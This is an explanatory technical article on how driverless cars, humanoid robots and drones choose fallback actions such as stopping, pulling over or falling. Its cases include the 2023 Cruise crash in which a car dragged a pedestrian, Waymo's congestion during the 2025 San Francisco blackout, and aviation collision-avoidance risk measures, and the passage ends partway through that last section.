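After an emergency stop, a driverless car's software has to decide whether to drive on. Sometimes the car can't continue because a sensor has failed, the road has flooded or it has just hit something, and what it does then is its fallback. Most fallbacks end with the car stopped. The car can hurt someone on the way to its stopping place, and once it has stopped, another driver can run into it or an ambulance can get stuck behind it.

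### What counts as a minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, calls the intended result of a fallback a minimal risk condition. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, quote its definition as a "stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Despite the name, the definition doesn't require the lowest available risk, so a car can satisfy it by stopping in one place even if another nearby would have been much safer. Koopman (2024) writes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that J3016 explicitly excludes safety from its scope.

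Official documents also differ on whether stopping in a traffic lane qualifies as a minimal risk condition. J3016 gives it as an example of a "failure mitigation strategy", which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, draft guidance for the UN's new rules, lists it as a possible end state. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says he has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to the J3016 definition. In his view, a car that pauses in live traffic where a human driver wouldn't is arguably level 3, which relies on a person to take over, rather than level 4, which handles its own fallback.

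A car has four main options, and each depends on something about its surroundings:

| Fallback | What has to be true for it to be safe |
|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Drivers behind can see the car and stop, and nobody urgently needs the lane |
| Pull over | The way to the roadside is clear, the map is right, and nobody is under the car |
| Continue slowly | The car can still see and brake well enough, and the danger ahead is smaller at low speed |
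| Ask a remote human | The connection works, someone is free to answer, the answer is right, and the car can wait safely |

Developers often choose a fallback by how much of the car still works. Cruise used a scale of five "degraded states", which the engineering consultancy Exponent reproduces in an analysis that Cruise (2024) released. In state 1, the car has a minor fault and finishes its shift. In state 2, it completes its trip under stricter limits and returns to the depot. In state 3, it pulls over. In state 4, it slows gradually while steering out of places such as intersections, and in state 5, it stops quickly in its lane.

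Such a scale is necessary because a car that can't steer can't pull over. But the ranking doesn't depend on who is behind, beside or underneath the car. A quick stop in the lane is a small problem on a quiet street at night but a serious one on a railroad crossing.

### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

At 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car was waiting in the right-hand lane at a red light at Market Street in San Francisco, with a Nissan beside it on the left. When the light turned green, both drove through the intersection. A woman was crossing the street on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and the impact threw her into the Cruise car's path.

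Exponent reconstructed what followed from the car's recorded data:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman; the Cruise car is going 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The software starts to brake and steer right, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph; the software identifies a side collision |
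| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation puts the car in a degraded state, and it begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the woman completely if its software had called for braking the moment she landed in its lane. Koopman takes this as proof that the car had enough time, although the calculation allows no time for detecting her. Responding to the Nissan's collision with her would have given the car another 2.1 seconds. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the impact might have been unavoidable even then, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation. The software had predicted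 paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider that they might collide.

After the impact, the car chose the wrong fallback and injured the woman further. Cruise's collision software selected a response based on what kind of object was involved, where the object hit the car and how severe the collision was estimated to be. It treated anything other than a motor vehicle or a large object as a vulnerable person, so its trouble classifying the woman made no difference at this stage. But it got the location wrong, because it inferred the point of impact from the object positions it had tracked just before. The car's lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane, so the software placed her at the car's side.

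A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. A side collision instead triggered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road to get clear of traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the first error.

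Pulling over could have achieved very little here. The car stood at the right-hand edge of the roadway, between a bike lane and the stopped Nissan, and moving forward 20 feet would hardly have changed the chance of another driver hitting it. The maneuver therefore created an extreme hazard to avoid a slight one. The system chose its response based on the category of collision, without weighing the benefit of moving against the chance that someone was under the car.

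The car stopped because its software reacted to the mismatch between the wheels, not because it had found her. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. Without the reaction to the mismatch, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Exponent describes the final stop as immediate, while Koopman identifies it as the gradual slowdown of Cruise's state 4, which fits the three seconds it took.

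Koopman objects mainly that the car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before anyone could assess the scene. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. He recommends that after any detected collision the car wait briefly for remote help, and that it not move until the software has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be under the car. Exponent gives him some support, finding that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

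Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favored clearing the road because of public criticism of robotaxis stranded in traffic. This is plausible, since such strandings had been in the news that summer. If he is right, Cruise's response to one hazard created by robotaxis, blocked streets, contributed to a worse one.

### What the recall changed

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 driving systems and describes the remedy as an update to the collision detection software. The company said that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on October 2. The report doesn't explain whether the software became better at locating an impact or stayed still after more kinds of collision. Locating impacts better would help only when the sensors provide enough information, and in the October 2 crash the car's body blocked the lidar's view. Staying still more often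 works without a good view, but it leaves more cars stopped in traffic after minor bumps.

That drawback is probably small, because the rule applies only after a collision, and collisions are much rarer than the faults and confusing scenes that cause most stops. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles with the old software. A fleet driving a million miles a week would therefore have one every 10 to 100 weeks.

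There is little evidence of how the new software behaved in service. Cruise installed it on its supervised test cars, but the company had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025. The agency had reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which five involved a collision and three an injury. The car had taken avoiding action before all five collisions, so reviewing the collisions alone would not have revealed a problem with what cars did after impact.

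### When a whole fleet asks for help at once

On December 20, 2025, a power outage cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Smith describes robotaxis that appeared to have stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, some blocking other robotaxis.

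The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but Waymo didn't publish the number of requests or the length of the waits, so we don't know how often the fallback failed. If even 1 percent of the crossings had involved a long wait, a car would have sat stationary at an intersection 70 times.

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. For one car, the reasoning is sound: a wait of half a minute costs little, and a wrong move at a dark intersection could kill someone. The flaw appears only when many cars need an answer at once. Suppose a fleet has N cars, each car drives for T minutes between requests, and the staff can answer at most μ requests a minute. If requests come faster than that, the average wait is about:

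W = N/μ − T

An invented fleet of 800 cars has staff who can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day each car asks once every 200 minutes, which makes 4 requests a minute, and someone is nearly always free. In a blackout each car might ask after every 10 minutes of driving. The average wait would be 800/40 − 10 = 10 minutes, so half the fleet would be standing still at any time. If the cars instead asked after every 25 minutes of driving, the staff would receive at most 32 requests a minute and could keep up. A moderate cut in requests can therefore remove most of the backlog.

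A waiting car also does more harm when other cars are waiting. If each lane of a two-lane street is blocked 1 percent of the time, independently of the other, the whole street is closed 0.01 percent of the time. At 30 percent per lane, it is closed 9 percent of the time, so 30 times as much waiting closes the street for 900 times as long. A designer who calculates the expected harm from a single car waiting in normal traffic will miss this effect, because the calculation assumes that other traffic can go around.

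Before Waymo published its account, Smith offered several explanations, which he labeled as speculation. The outage might have cut the wireless connection, the cars might have rejected the staff's suggestions, or the company might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's account is evidence of an overload but doesn't show how well the company managed the queue. Smith's advice about the queue is still useful, because staff may first have to free the car that is blocking others, which is difficult if the system treats every car as an independent case.

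Waymo paused its service during the outage, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the cars' requests to staff, but it creates a new hazard because a car will sometimes go when a person would have told it to wait. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the staff's answers had changed what a car did.

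Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, list similar earlier clusters. About ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. Several others pulled over during a storm in Austin in 2024 and partly obstructed traffic, including on a ramp. In each city the cars ran the same software and met the same trigger, so they failed in the same way at the same time.

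### Slowing down without stopping

Continuing slowly can be a good fallback when lower speed reduces the danger, as it does in fog, but it works less well when the danger remains at any speed. Waymo's flood recall, 26E026, covered cars that could slow for deep water without stopping. It followed an incident with an empty car on April 20, 2026, on a road with a 40 mph limit. The recall's cause field is blank, so people outside the company can't tell whether the car misjudged the water, chose the wrong fallback or failed in some other way.

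Waymo could apply the interim remedy without knowing the cause. According to NHTSA's copy of the filing, the company changed its maps and weather controls the same day to keep all 3,791 affected systems off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Like Waymo's freeway restrictions, these limits make the fallback less important because fewer cars need it, but they rely on the company predicting where the water will be.

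### Research on unsafe stops

Several papers from 2026 argue that engineers have treated stopping as safer than it is. Tandon and colleagues point out that a minimal risk condition depends on the surroundings being able to adapt to a stationary vehicle. In one of their cases, a robotaxi reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to the victims. The car hit nobody, so a collision-based safety measure would have recorded no harm.

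The collection shows that stops can be dangerous, but not how often, because it doesn't count the stops that went well. Its table of stopping incidents also includes the Cruise crash in which the car dragged a woman. She would have been better off if the car had stayed stopped, so a designer who took that crash as a reason to avoid stopping would be drawing the wrong lesson.

Brettin and colleagues describe their earlier simulation of a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and judged the maneuver unsafe under their assumptions. They conclude that a car that stops without analyzing its environment has not performed a minimal risk maneuver, even if it ends up in a minimal risk condition.

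The same paper identifies a weakness in relying on remote operators. Suppose a car's software can't handle a construction site, so an operator guides it in. If the connection then fails, the operator can no longer steer, and the car is somewhere its software was never designed to handle. The paper proposes allowing remote operation only where a dedicated system on the car could still stop it properly without the operator. This would rule out some of the places where remote help is most useful, but without this limit, the car would have no reliable fallback if the connection failed.

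Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons a car might stop, from flash ice to a passenger grabbing the controls, and argue that the reason should determine what the car does next. A remote operator has to understand the situation, confirm that the cause has gone and plan a way back into traffic, possibly after hours of monotony and while looking after other cars. Kröger and Brettin consider mistakes likely under these conditions but still think human help is indispensable while the technology is new.

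### What current rules require

Under European Union rules quoted by Kröger and Brettin, a fully automated vehicle may leave a minimal risk condition only after self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause is gone. This would be a good rule for the Cruise crash if the car's first stop had counted as a minimal risk condition. But that stop lasted a twentieth of a second on the way to a different stopping place, so a manufacturer could argue that the car had not reached the condition yet. The rules also don't cover a vehicle whose fault nobody can clear on the spot. In Switzerland, only a driver who is physically present may move such a car if its software can't.

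UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the responsible forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved a UN regulation on automated driving in June. The United Nations (2026) formally notified member countries of the draft, numbered 185, on July 30. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't enter into force before the end of January 2027.

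The regulation gives manufacturers a lot of freedom. It relies more on a company's safety management, written safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The draft guidance explains that the requirements set out when a vehicle must reach its fallback condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops. The vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, but it may be in its lane, on the shoulder, past a highway exit or in the nearest parking space.

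The UN texts now use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is more modest and more accurate than "minimal risk condition". Smith regrets the change, presumably because the new term sets a lower standard.

Manufacturers have to report when a vehicle fails to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE, the engineering body behind J3016, notes in its proposal about that requirement, *ADS* (2026), that they do not have to report when a vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occur on the way. A car that parks across a fire station's exit could therefore count as a success. Regulators who want to learn about harmful fallbacks would need reports of both kinds of event.

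None of this automatically binds robotaxi companies in the United States, which belongs to a separate agreement on global vehicle rules. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country in that agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting a new rule, but may conclude that it can't adopt it.

### Ranking fallbacks by situation

Since the rules leave the choice open, a designer needs a way to compare fallbacks. The expected harm of each has a part that arises on the way to the stopping place and a part that grows with the time spent there:

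expected harm = harm on the way + (harm per minute at the stopping place × minutes until someone clears the car)

Consider a car with a failing sensor on a 45 mph road. It can stop in its lane, pull over onto a shoulder 200 meters ahead, or continue slowly to a parking lot a kilometer away. The harms in this table are invented:

| Fallback | On the way | Per minute there | Total, 2-minute wait | Total, 30-minute wait | Total, 2-hour wait |
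|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 3.05 | 12.05 |
| Pull over | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Continue to the parking lot | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Stopping in the lane is best for waits of less than about four minutes, and the parking lot is best for waits of more than 110 minutes, so no fixed ranking of fallbacks is right for every wait. The wait depends on how many other cars need help, so the operations center should send the current waiting time to the software that ranks fallbacks. In a blackout, a car that would normally pause in its lane for an answer should find somewhere to park first.

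Before the comparison, the software removes any option that the car can no longer carry out. It then checks the remaining ones against the surroundings. The following order is a reasonable starting point, which a team would have to test against its own estimates:

| Situation | First choice | When to choose something else |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor has failed, but the car can steer and see | Pull over | The roadside is a ramp, a bike lane in use or an emergency exit |
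| The car can no longer steer or see reliably | Brake gently to a stop in the lane, with hazard lights on | The car is about to enter a railroad crossing or intersection and can stop before it |
| A traffic light is dark and the car is working normally | Treat it as a four-way stop | Police are directing traffic, or the car can't see the cross street |
| The road ahead is flooded or closed | Stop well before it and turn back | A vehicle close behind makes an abrupt stop dangerous |
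| The connection fails during remote driving | Carry out a stop that the car planned in advance and keeps updating | The planned stopping place is no longer clear |
| An emergency vehicle can't get past | Move the shortest distance that lets it through | The car has just had a collision |
| The car has hit something it can't identify | Stop and stay there | Staying is clearly more dangerous than moving |

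Teams should test every row with one car and with several hundred that meet the same trigger within a few minutes. Stopping in the lane, for example, may be acceptable when one car's computer fails but not when a faulty software update disables the whole fleet during rush hour. Robots and drones need different rows because some of them fall when they stop.

### When the car does not know what it has hit

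The last row needs more detail, because the software has to act on poor information about a possible life-threatening injury. The Cruise crash suggests the following sequence:

1. Stop and hold the brakes. Any plan to clear the road waits until the software or a person has ruled out someone under the car.
2. Account for everyone who was nearby. If the software tracked a pedestrian a few seconds earlier and now can't find them, it should assume that the person may be underneath. Cruise's software last classified the woman correctly 0.3 seconds before the impact.
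3. Treat physical signs as evidence. If the car has started to move, then wheel slip, unexpected resistance or a limb in a side camera should stop it at once. Traction control activated five seconds before the Cruise car came to its final stop.
4. Call remote staff and emergency services together, and send continuous video. Cruise's remote staff first received a three-second clip of the collision. According to Koopman, a bystander alerted the emergency dispatchers, and there is no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever did.
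5. Leave any later movement to people at the scene. The Cruise car came to rest with a tire on the woman's leg, and the responders asked for it to stay in place while they freed her.

A car may still have to move if fire or fast traffic threatens everyone involved. The action threshold can determine when this is justified. Suppose that moving adds a harm of 80 if someone is trapped under the car. Waiting eight minutes on a city street, the time emergency responders took to reach the Cruise car, might have an expected harm of 0.02. Moving is then better only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 0.02/80, or one in 4,000. When a car has just hit something unidentified, its software can hardly ever establish that the chance is that low.

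In a live freeway lane at night, the same wait might have an expected harm of 2, including the danger to anyone trapped if another vehicle hits the car. That raises the limit to 2.5 percent, so a car that has probably struck a piece of tire may pull over. It should move at walking pace and stop if a wheel meets resistance.

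## Stopping robots and drones without causing a fall

A stopped car stays put when switched off, so being parked can serve as a minimal risk condition. But a walking robot falls over without power, and a hovering drone drops. Even a fixed robot arm can drop its load if its gripper needs power to hold on, as suction and electromagnetic grippers do.

The usual emergency stop for an industrial arm cuts power to the motors, and brakes then hold the joints still. A Unitree H1, a 104-pound humanoid robot 5.9 feet tall, collapses if someone cuts its power. If it toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 16 mph. It could fall on a person pressing a stop button on its body.

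### Stop categories

The standard for the electrical equipment of machines, EN 60204-1, defines three kinds of stop:

| Category | What happens | Effect on a walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | It falls |
| 1 | The machine stops under power, and then power goes off | It stops, then falls unless it has first sat or lain down |
| 2 | The machine stops under power, and power stays on | It keeps standing for as long as its balancing software works |

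An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. A humanoid that halts and keeps balancing seems closest to category 2, although *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tentatively compares it to category 1.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a 3-by-1.5-meter work cell in which a small humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, moves small cubes. A light curtain, which detects anyone crossing its beams, guards the open side. Engineers can assess the curtain, the emergency stop button and the safety controller with existing standards. In a Siemens reference design for an ordinary machine, a pair of switches finally cuts the power, with an estimated one dangerous failure in about 690 million hours. The humanoid cell replaces those switches with a wireless message and the robot's balancing software, for which nobody has established a failure rate.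 The team calls this the "fail-passive gap" because an ordinary machine, unlike the humanoid, stays safe without power or working software.

The robot's stopping time also determines how far away people must be. Ding and colleagues measured 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for the mechanical stop and estimated a worst-case total response time of about 1.1 seconds. At the standard's walking speed of 1.6 meters per second, a person covers almost 1.8 meters in that time, which is more than the cell's shorter side. That estimate assumes a typical wireless delay. With the longest delay the system tolerates, the response takes nearly 1.3 seconds, and the person covers about 2 meters. These distances don't account for the robot walking toward the person.

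Braking too abruptly can knock a legged robot off balance, and a robot with one foot in the air generally has to complete its step before it can stand still. In 12 tests that interrupted communication with the safety controller, the G1 always came to a balanced stop within 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but a robot that fell in 22 percent of such stops would still pass all 12 tests about 5 percent of the time.

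### What the robot standards cover

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, still assumes that a robot is safe once it has stopped or lost power, according to Ding and colleagues. Related standards don't fill this gap. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that actively balance, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover robots in industrial settings.

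The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", whether they have legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft, so its requirements can still change and a manufacturer can't yet certify a robot to it. DIN, the German standards body, began work on the European version in January 2026. The draft leaves out some hazards, including loads such as molten metal or acid that could do more harm if dropped than the falling robot would.

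Until the standard is finished, a designer has to justify each kind of stop for each situation. Cutting power may be right when a humanoid is sitting, lying down or hanging from a secure support. When it is walking, the designer has to compare the harm of a fall with the harm the robot could do if the power stays on, allowing for the chance that the balancing software itself has failed.

### Incidents with drones and humanoids

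In each of these cases, an automatic response caused a crash or may have endangered people:

| Incident | Original hazard | Induced hazard | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Amazon drones, Oregon, December 2024 | Propellers turning after a landing | Drones falling from about 200 feet | Strong for the false altitude reading |
| Aurora aircraft, Virginia, June 2019 | Abnormal motor speeds and lost data | Loss of lift during an automatic landing | Strong, based on recorded flight data |
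| Amazon drone, Oregon, February 2025 | Another drone overhead | Collision with a cart below | Strong for the descent, weak for what followed |
| Suspended Unitree H1, China, May 2025 | Apparent loss of balance | Flailing limbs near two workers | Weak, based on video and commentary |

On December 16, 2024, one of Amazon's six-propeller MK30 delivery drones cut power to its propellers 217 feet above a test range, and a second did the same at 183 feet four minutes later, according to The Star's *Amazon removed backup landing sensors before drone crashes* (2025). Without air resistance, an object dropped from 217 feet lands at about 80 mph. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's probable cause for one of the crashes, an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update" that led to a loss of engine power in flight.

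The official probable cause doesn't mention landing. According to Bloomberg's account of the investigation, summarized in Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*, the drones wrongly registered a landing, which triggered an automatic shutdown. This explanation fits the probable cause well. Bloomberg's account also says the faulty readings were made worse by rain and by a software change that made the lidar sensors more sensitive. The probable cause mentions the software change but not the rain.

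Shutting down after landing protects anyone who approaches the propellers. But if cutting power in the air does 1,000 times as much harm as letting the propellers turn for a few more seconds on the ground, the software should cut power only when the probability that the drone has landed exceeds 99.9 percent. A drone can't have landed if it was 200 feet up one second earlier, so checking its recent altitude would have helped unless the altitude readings had been wrong for some time.

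Amazon had removed its earlier model's "squat switches", metal prongs that confirm contact with the ground. Restoring them would help only if the software required the switches and the lidar to agree, as the Aurora crash shows. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes a prototype passenger aircraft, flying with no one aboard, whose test team noticed abnormal motor speeds and ordered an automatic landing. The aircraft had squat switches, but its software also accepted a spike in acceleration as proof of landing. Vibration caused such a spike, the motors went to idle in the air, and the aircraft fell onto the runway. Normal landings used the same logic, so the early landing exposed an existing fault.

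If each of two independent signals falsely indicates a landing once in 10,000 flights, software that cuts power on either signal will do so wrongly about once in 5,000 flights. Software that requires both at once will do so at most once in 100 million. The drawback of requiring both is that a stuck switch would leave the propellers turning on the ground, so the drone would need a warning light and a way for staff to shut it down remotely.

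In February 2025, Amazon was testing how its MK30 delivery drone would respond to another aircraft. While the MK30 hovered at a delivery spot where the team had placed a cart, an employee flew a second drone above it. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended and struck the cart, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). It came to rest on the ground, then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB attributed the accident to the failure to stay clear of the cart but didn't explain the climb. Its investigators didn't visit the site and relied on Amazon's account.

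Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of an induced hazard, because the drone moved away from one obstacle and into another. It happened in a test designed to include both obstacles, and it is much better to find such a hazard there than in a customer's yard. The same kind of emergency landing, which Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", worked in Texas that November after an MK30 clipped an internet cable, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

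The humanoid case is much less certain. In the video, an H1 hanging from a crane starts to flail its arms and legs, knocks over equipment and forces two men to back away. heise online's *Malfunction* says the engineers switched it off, while Ngo (2025), in *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*, says one of them regained control by adjusting its support. The factory is unknown. New Atlas' commentary *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* suggests that balancing software may register a tether at the head as a loss of balance and make dramatic corrections, but no investigation has been published.

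A later incident makes the explanation more plausible. VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* reports that another H1 thrashed about in 2025, and that its operator, Cix Liv, blamed his team for running a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. Liv released no data, and the two incidents may have had different causes. Cutting power is probably the safest response when a robot is suspended, since the support prevents a fall. A designer could also have the software check for weight on the feet before it allows strong balancing movements.

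These cases don't show how common such accidents are. In *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, Wen (2026) coded 126 humanoid events. The most frequent type was a fall onto a person, with 18 cases, while six events involved stopping or restarting. Half the events came from online videos and the rest from papers and demonstration reports, so the figures describe the kinds of danger people have recorded, not injury rates.

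### Teaching a robot to fall

When a fall is unavoidable, a robot can still influence how it lands. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a falling policy for the G1. A small neural network monitors the robot's joints and orientation while it walks. When the network predicts a fall, on average about 0.4 seconds before impact, the falling policy takes over.

The reward function penalizes force on the robot's joints, excessive torque on its motors, and contact forces. The contact penalty is roughly:

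average of (weight × force) + 0.3 × largest (weight × force)

The force excludes the body part's own weight. The weighting factor is 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for parts such as the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. These factors reflect repair costs and how much the robot needs each part. A force on the head therefore counts as much as a force 2,000 times as large on the torso.

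Meng and colleagues compared the policy with other responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls:

| Response | Average peak contact force | Falls that hit the head or hands |
|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 newtons | 99% |
| Damping, in which the motors only resist movement | 3,138 newtons | 56% |
| Learned fall | 1,279 newtons | 0.7% |

On a real G1, the learned fall reduced the peak impulse, a measure of the blow to the whole body, by 22 percent compared with damping. This supports the simulation results, but the test didn't measure contact force, which fell much more in simulation. The policy also works reliably only on nearly flat ground, so it doesn't cover stairs, where falls can be worst.

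In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) simulated G1 falls after pushes and motor failures. Cutting power, which removed all torque, did even worse than passive resistance and gave the worst results on contact force, energy of movement and impacts at the joints' limits. An early reward for bracing taught the robot to push its arms straight against the ground, which would probably have broken them. The researchers then rewarded low damage instead of a particular posture, and the trained policy braced the body with bent arms.

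### Deciding when to fall

A robot that can fall safely still needs a rule for when to fall. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 to stop upright on command and to estimate whether it could. Starting from unfamiliar movements, it stopped successfully in 96.4 percent of 179,650 simulated attempts. The success rate stayed above 94 percent at speeds below 2 meters per second but dropped at around 2 to 3 meters per second, which is a reason to limit walking speed near people.

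Under the strictest rule, the robot attempts an upright stop only if two estimates have both been favorable for five consecutive control steps, or a tenth of a second. Otherwise it switches to damping and falls. In a test of 16,161 stops, 797 would have failed if the robot had always tried to stay upright. The rule allowed only 31 of those failed attempts, but it also prevented 1,491 attempts that would have succeeded. The robot would therefore fall 2,288 times under this rule, compared with 797 if it always tried to stay upright.

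The rule replaces 766 failed stops with 2,257 deliberate falls, so it reduces total harm only if a failed stop is at least 2.9 times as harmful as a deliberate fall. In Meng and colleagues' figures, continuing to walk produced 1.3 times the contact force of damping and 3.2 times that of the learned fall. The strict rule may therefore do more harm than good with damping, but could be worthwhile with a better way of falling. Contact force is only a rough measure of harm, and a failed stop may differ from a failed walk, but a designer should make this comparison before choosing the strictest setting.

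*Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives robots doing flips an option between continuing and taking a protective fall, which is to abort the flip and land on their feet. Under the largest simulated disturbances, the G1 robot's head hit something in 62 percent of runs if it continued the flip, 17 percent if it aborted and 4 percent if it used a protective fall. The software continues the flip as long as the predicted chance of avoiding a fall exceeds 20 percent. If the predictions are accurate, a robot with a 75 percent chance of falling would continue even when aborting would almost certainly work. The researchers chose this threshold to interrupt no more than 1 percent of stable flips. That choice is reasonable for a laboratory but would be hard to defend with people nearby.

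### Harm to people nearby

None of these rewards includes harm to people. Those used by Meng, Shi and Ju's teams to train falling policies score damage to the robot, and Long's concerns stopping upright. Landing on a person would usually produce less contact force than landing on concrete, so Meng and colleagues' formula would score it as better. Their policy can't learn to aim for people or to avoid them, because training included no people and the robot senses only its own body.

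Some protective movements may also increase the danger to anything nearby. Shi and colleagues' robot spreads its legs to lower itself, and Meng and colleagues' robot sometimes turns its waist 180 degrees. Both movements could protect the robot while sweeping its limbs through a larger area.

A designer can add the missing term by minimizing:

damage to the robot + expected harm to people

In an invented example, falling forward does 2 units of damage to the robot and has a 30 percent chance of causing a person an injury of severity 60, for an expected total of 20. Falling backward does 10 units of damage to the robot's head and has a 1 percent chance of causing the same injury, for an expected total of 10.6. The robot should fall backward, but a reward based only on damage to the robot would favor falling forward.

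To avoid hitting people as it falls, a robot needs sensors that can locate them. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) describes a policy that uses a depth camera to find surfaces the robot can brace against during a fall. If such a policy were trained without people or a penalty for touching them, it might brace the robot against a bystander's shoulder. Adding vision could therefore increase the danger of a reward that ignores people.

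Even a robot trained with a good reward has little time to react as it falls. A bystander can hardly step away in 0.4 seconds, and the robot may be unable to change direction that late. People therefore need to stay farther away than the robot's height plus the distance it could travel before landing. Padding still works when the battery fails, so it can help where software can't. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports repeated trials in which a humanoid with protective padding and a learned way of falling suffered no structural damage. Separate tests would be needed to show how much the padding protects a person underneath.

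## Measuring the collisions that avoidance causes

A crash record shows which collisions happened, but not which of them would have happened without the avoiding action. An evaluator needs to know both to judge the action. Aviation engineers have estimated both for decades, because an instruction to climb or descend can move an airliner into another aircraft's path as well as out of it.

### Induced and unresolved risk

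Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells pilots to change their climb or descent if a collision seems likely. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), TCAS first extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the paths pass too close, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilots take five seconds to respond, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. Of the possible instructions in that direction, it then gives the weakest one that provides enough separation.

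Jet airliners collide in midair about once every 650 million flight hours. At today's traffic of about 75 million hours a year, that is roughly one collision every nine years, far too few to show whether a change to TCAS helps. Engineers therefore simulate encounters and count near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The standard measure of safety is:

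risk ratio = probability of a near collision with the system / probability without it

The risk ratio is the sum of the unresolved risk and the induced risk. Unresolved near collisions happen both with and without the system, while induced ones happen only with it. Each risk is the number of near collisions of that type divided by the total number of near collisions without the system.

Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, calculated both parts from 500,000 simulated encounters. When both aircraft had version 7.1, the results were:

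| Pilots' response | Unresolved | Induced | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both crews follow their instructions | 1.28% | 0.31% | 1.59% |
| One crew ignores them | 5.34% | 4.27% | 9.61% |

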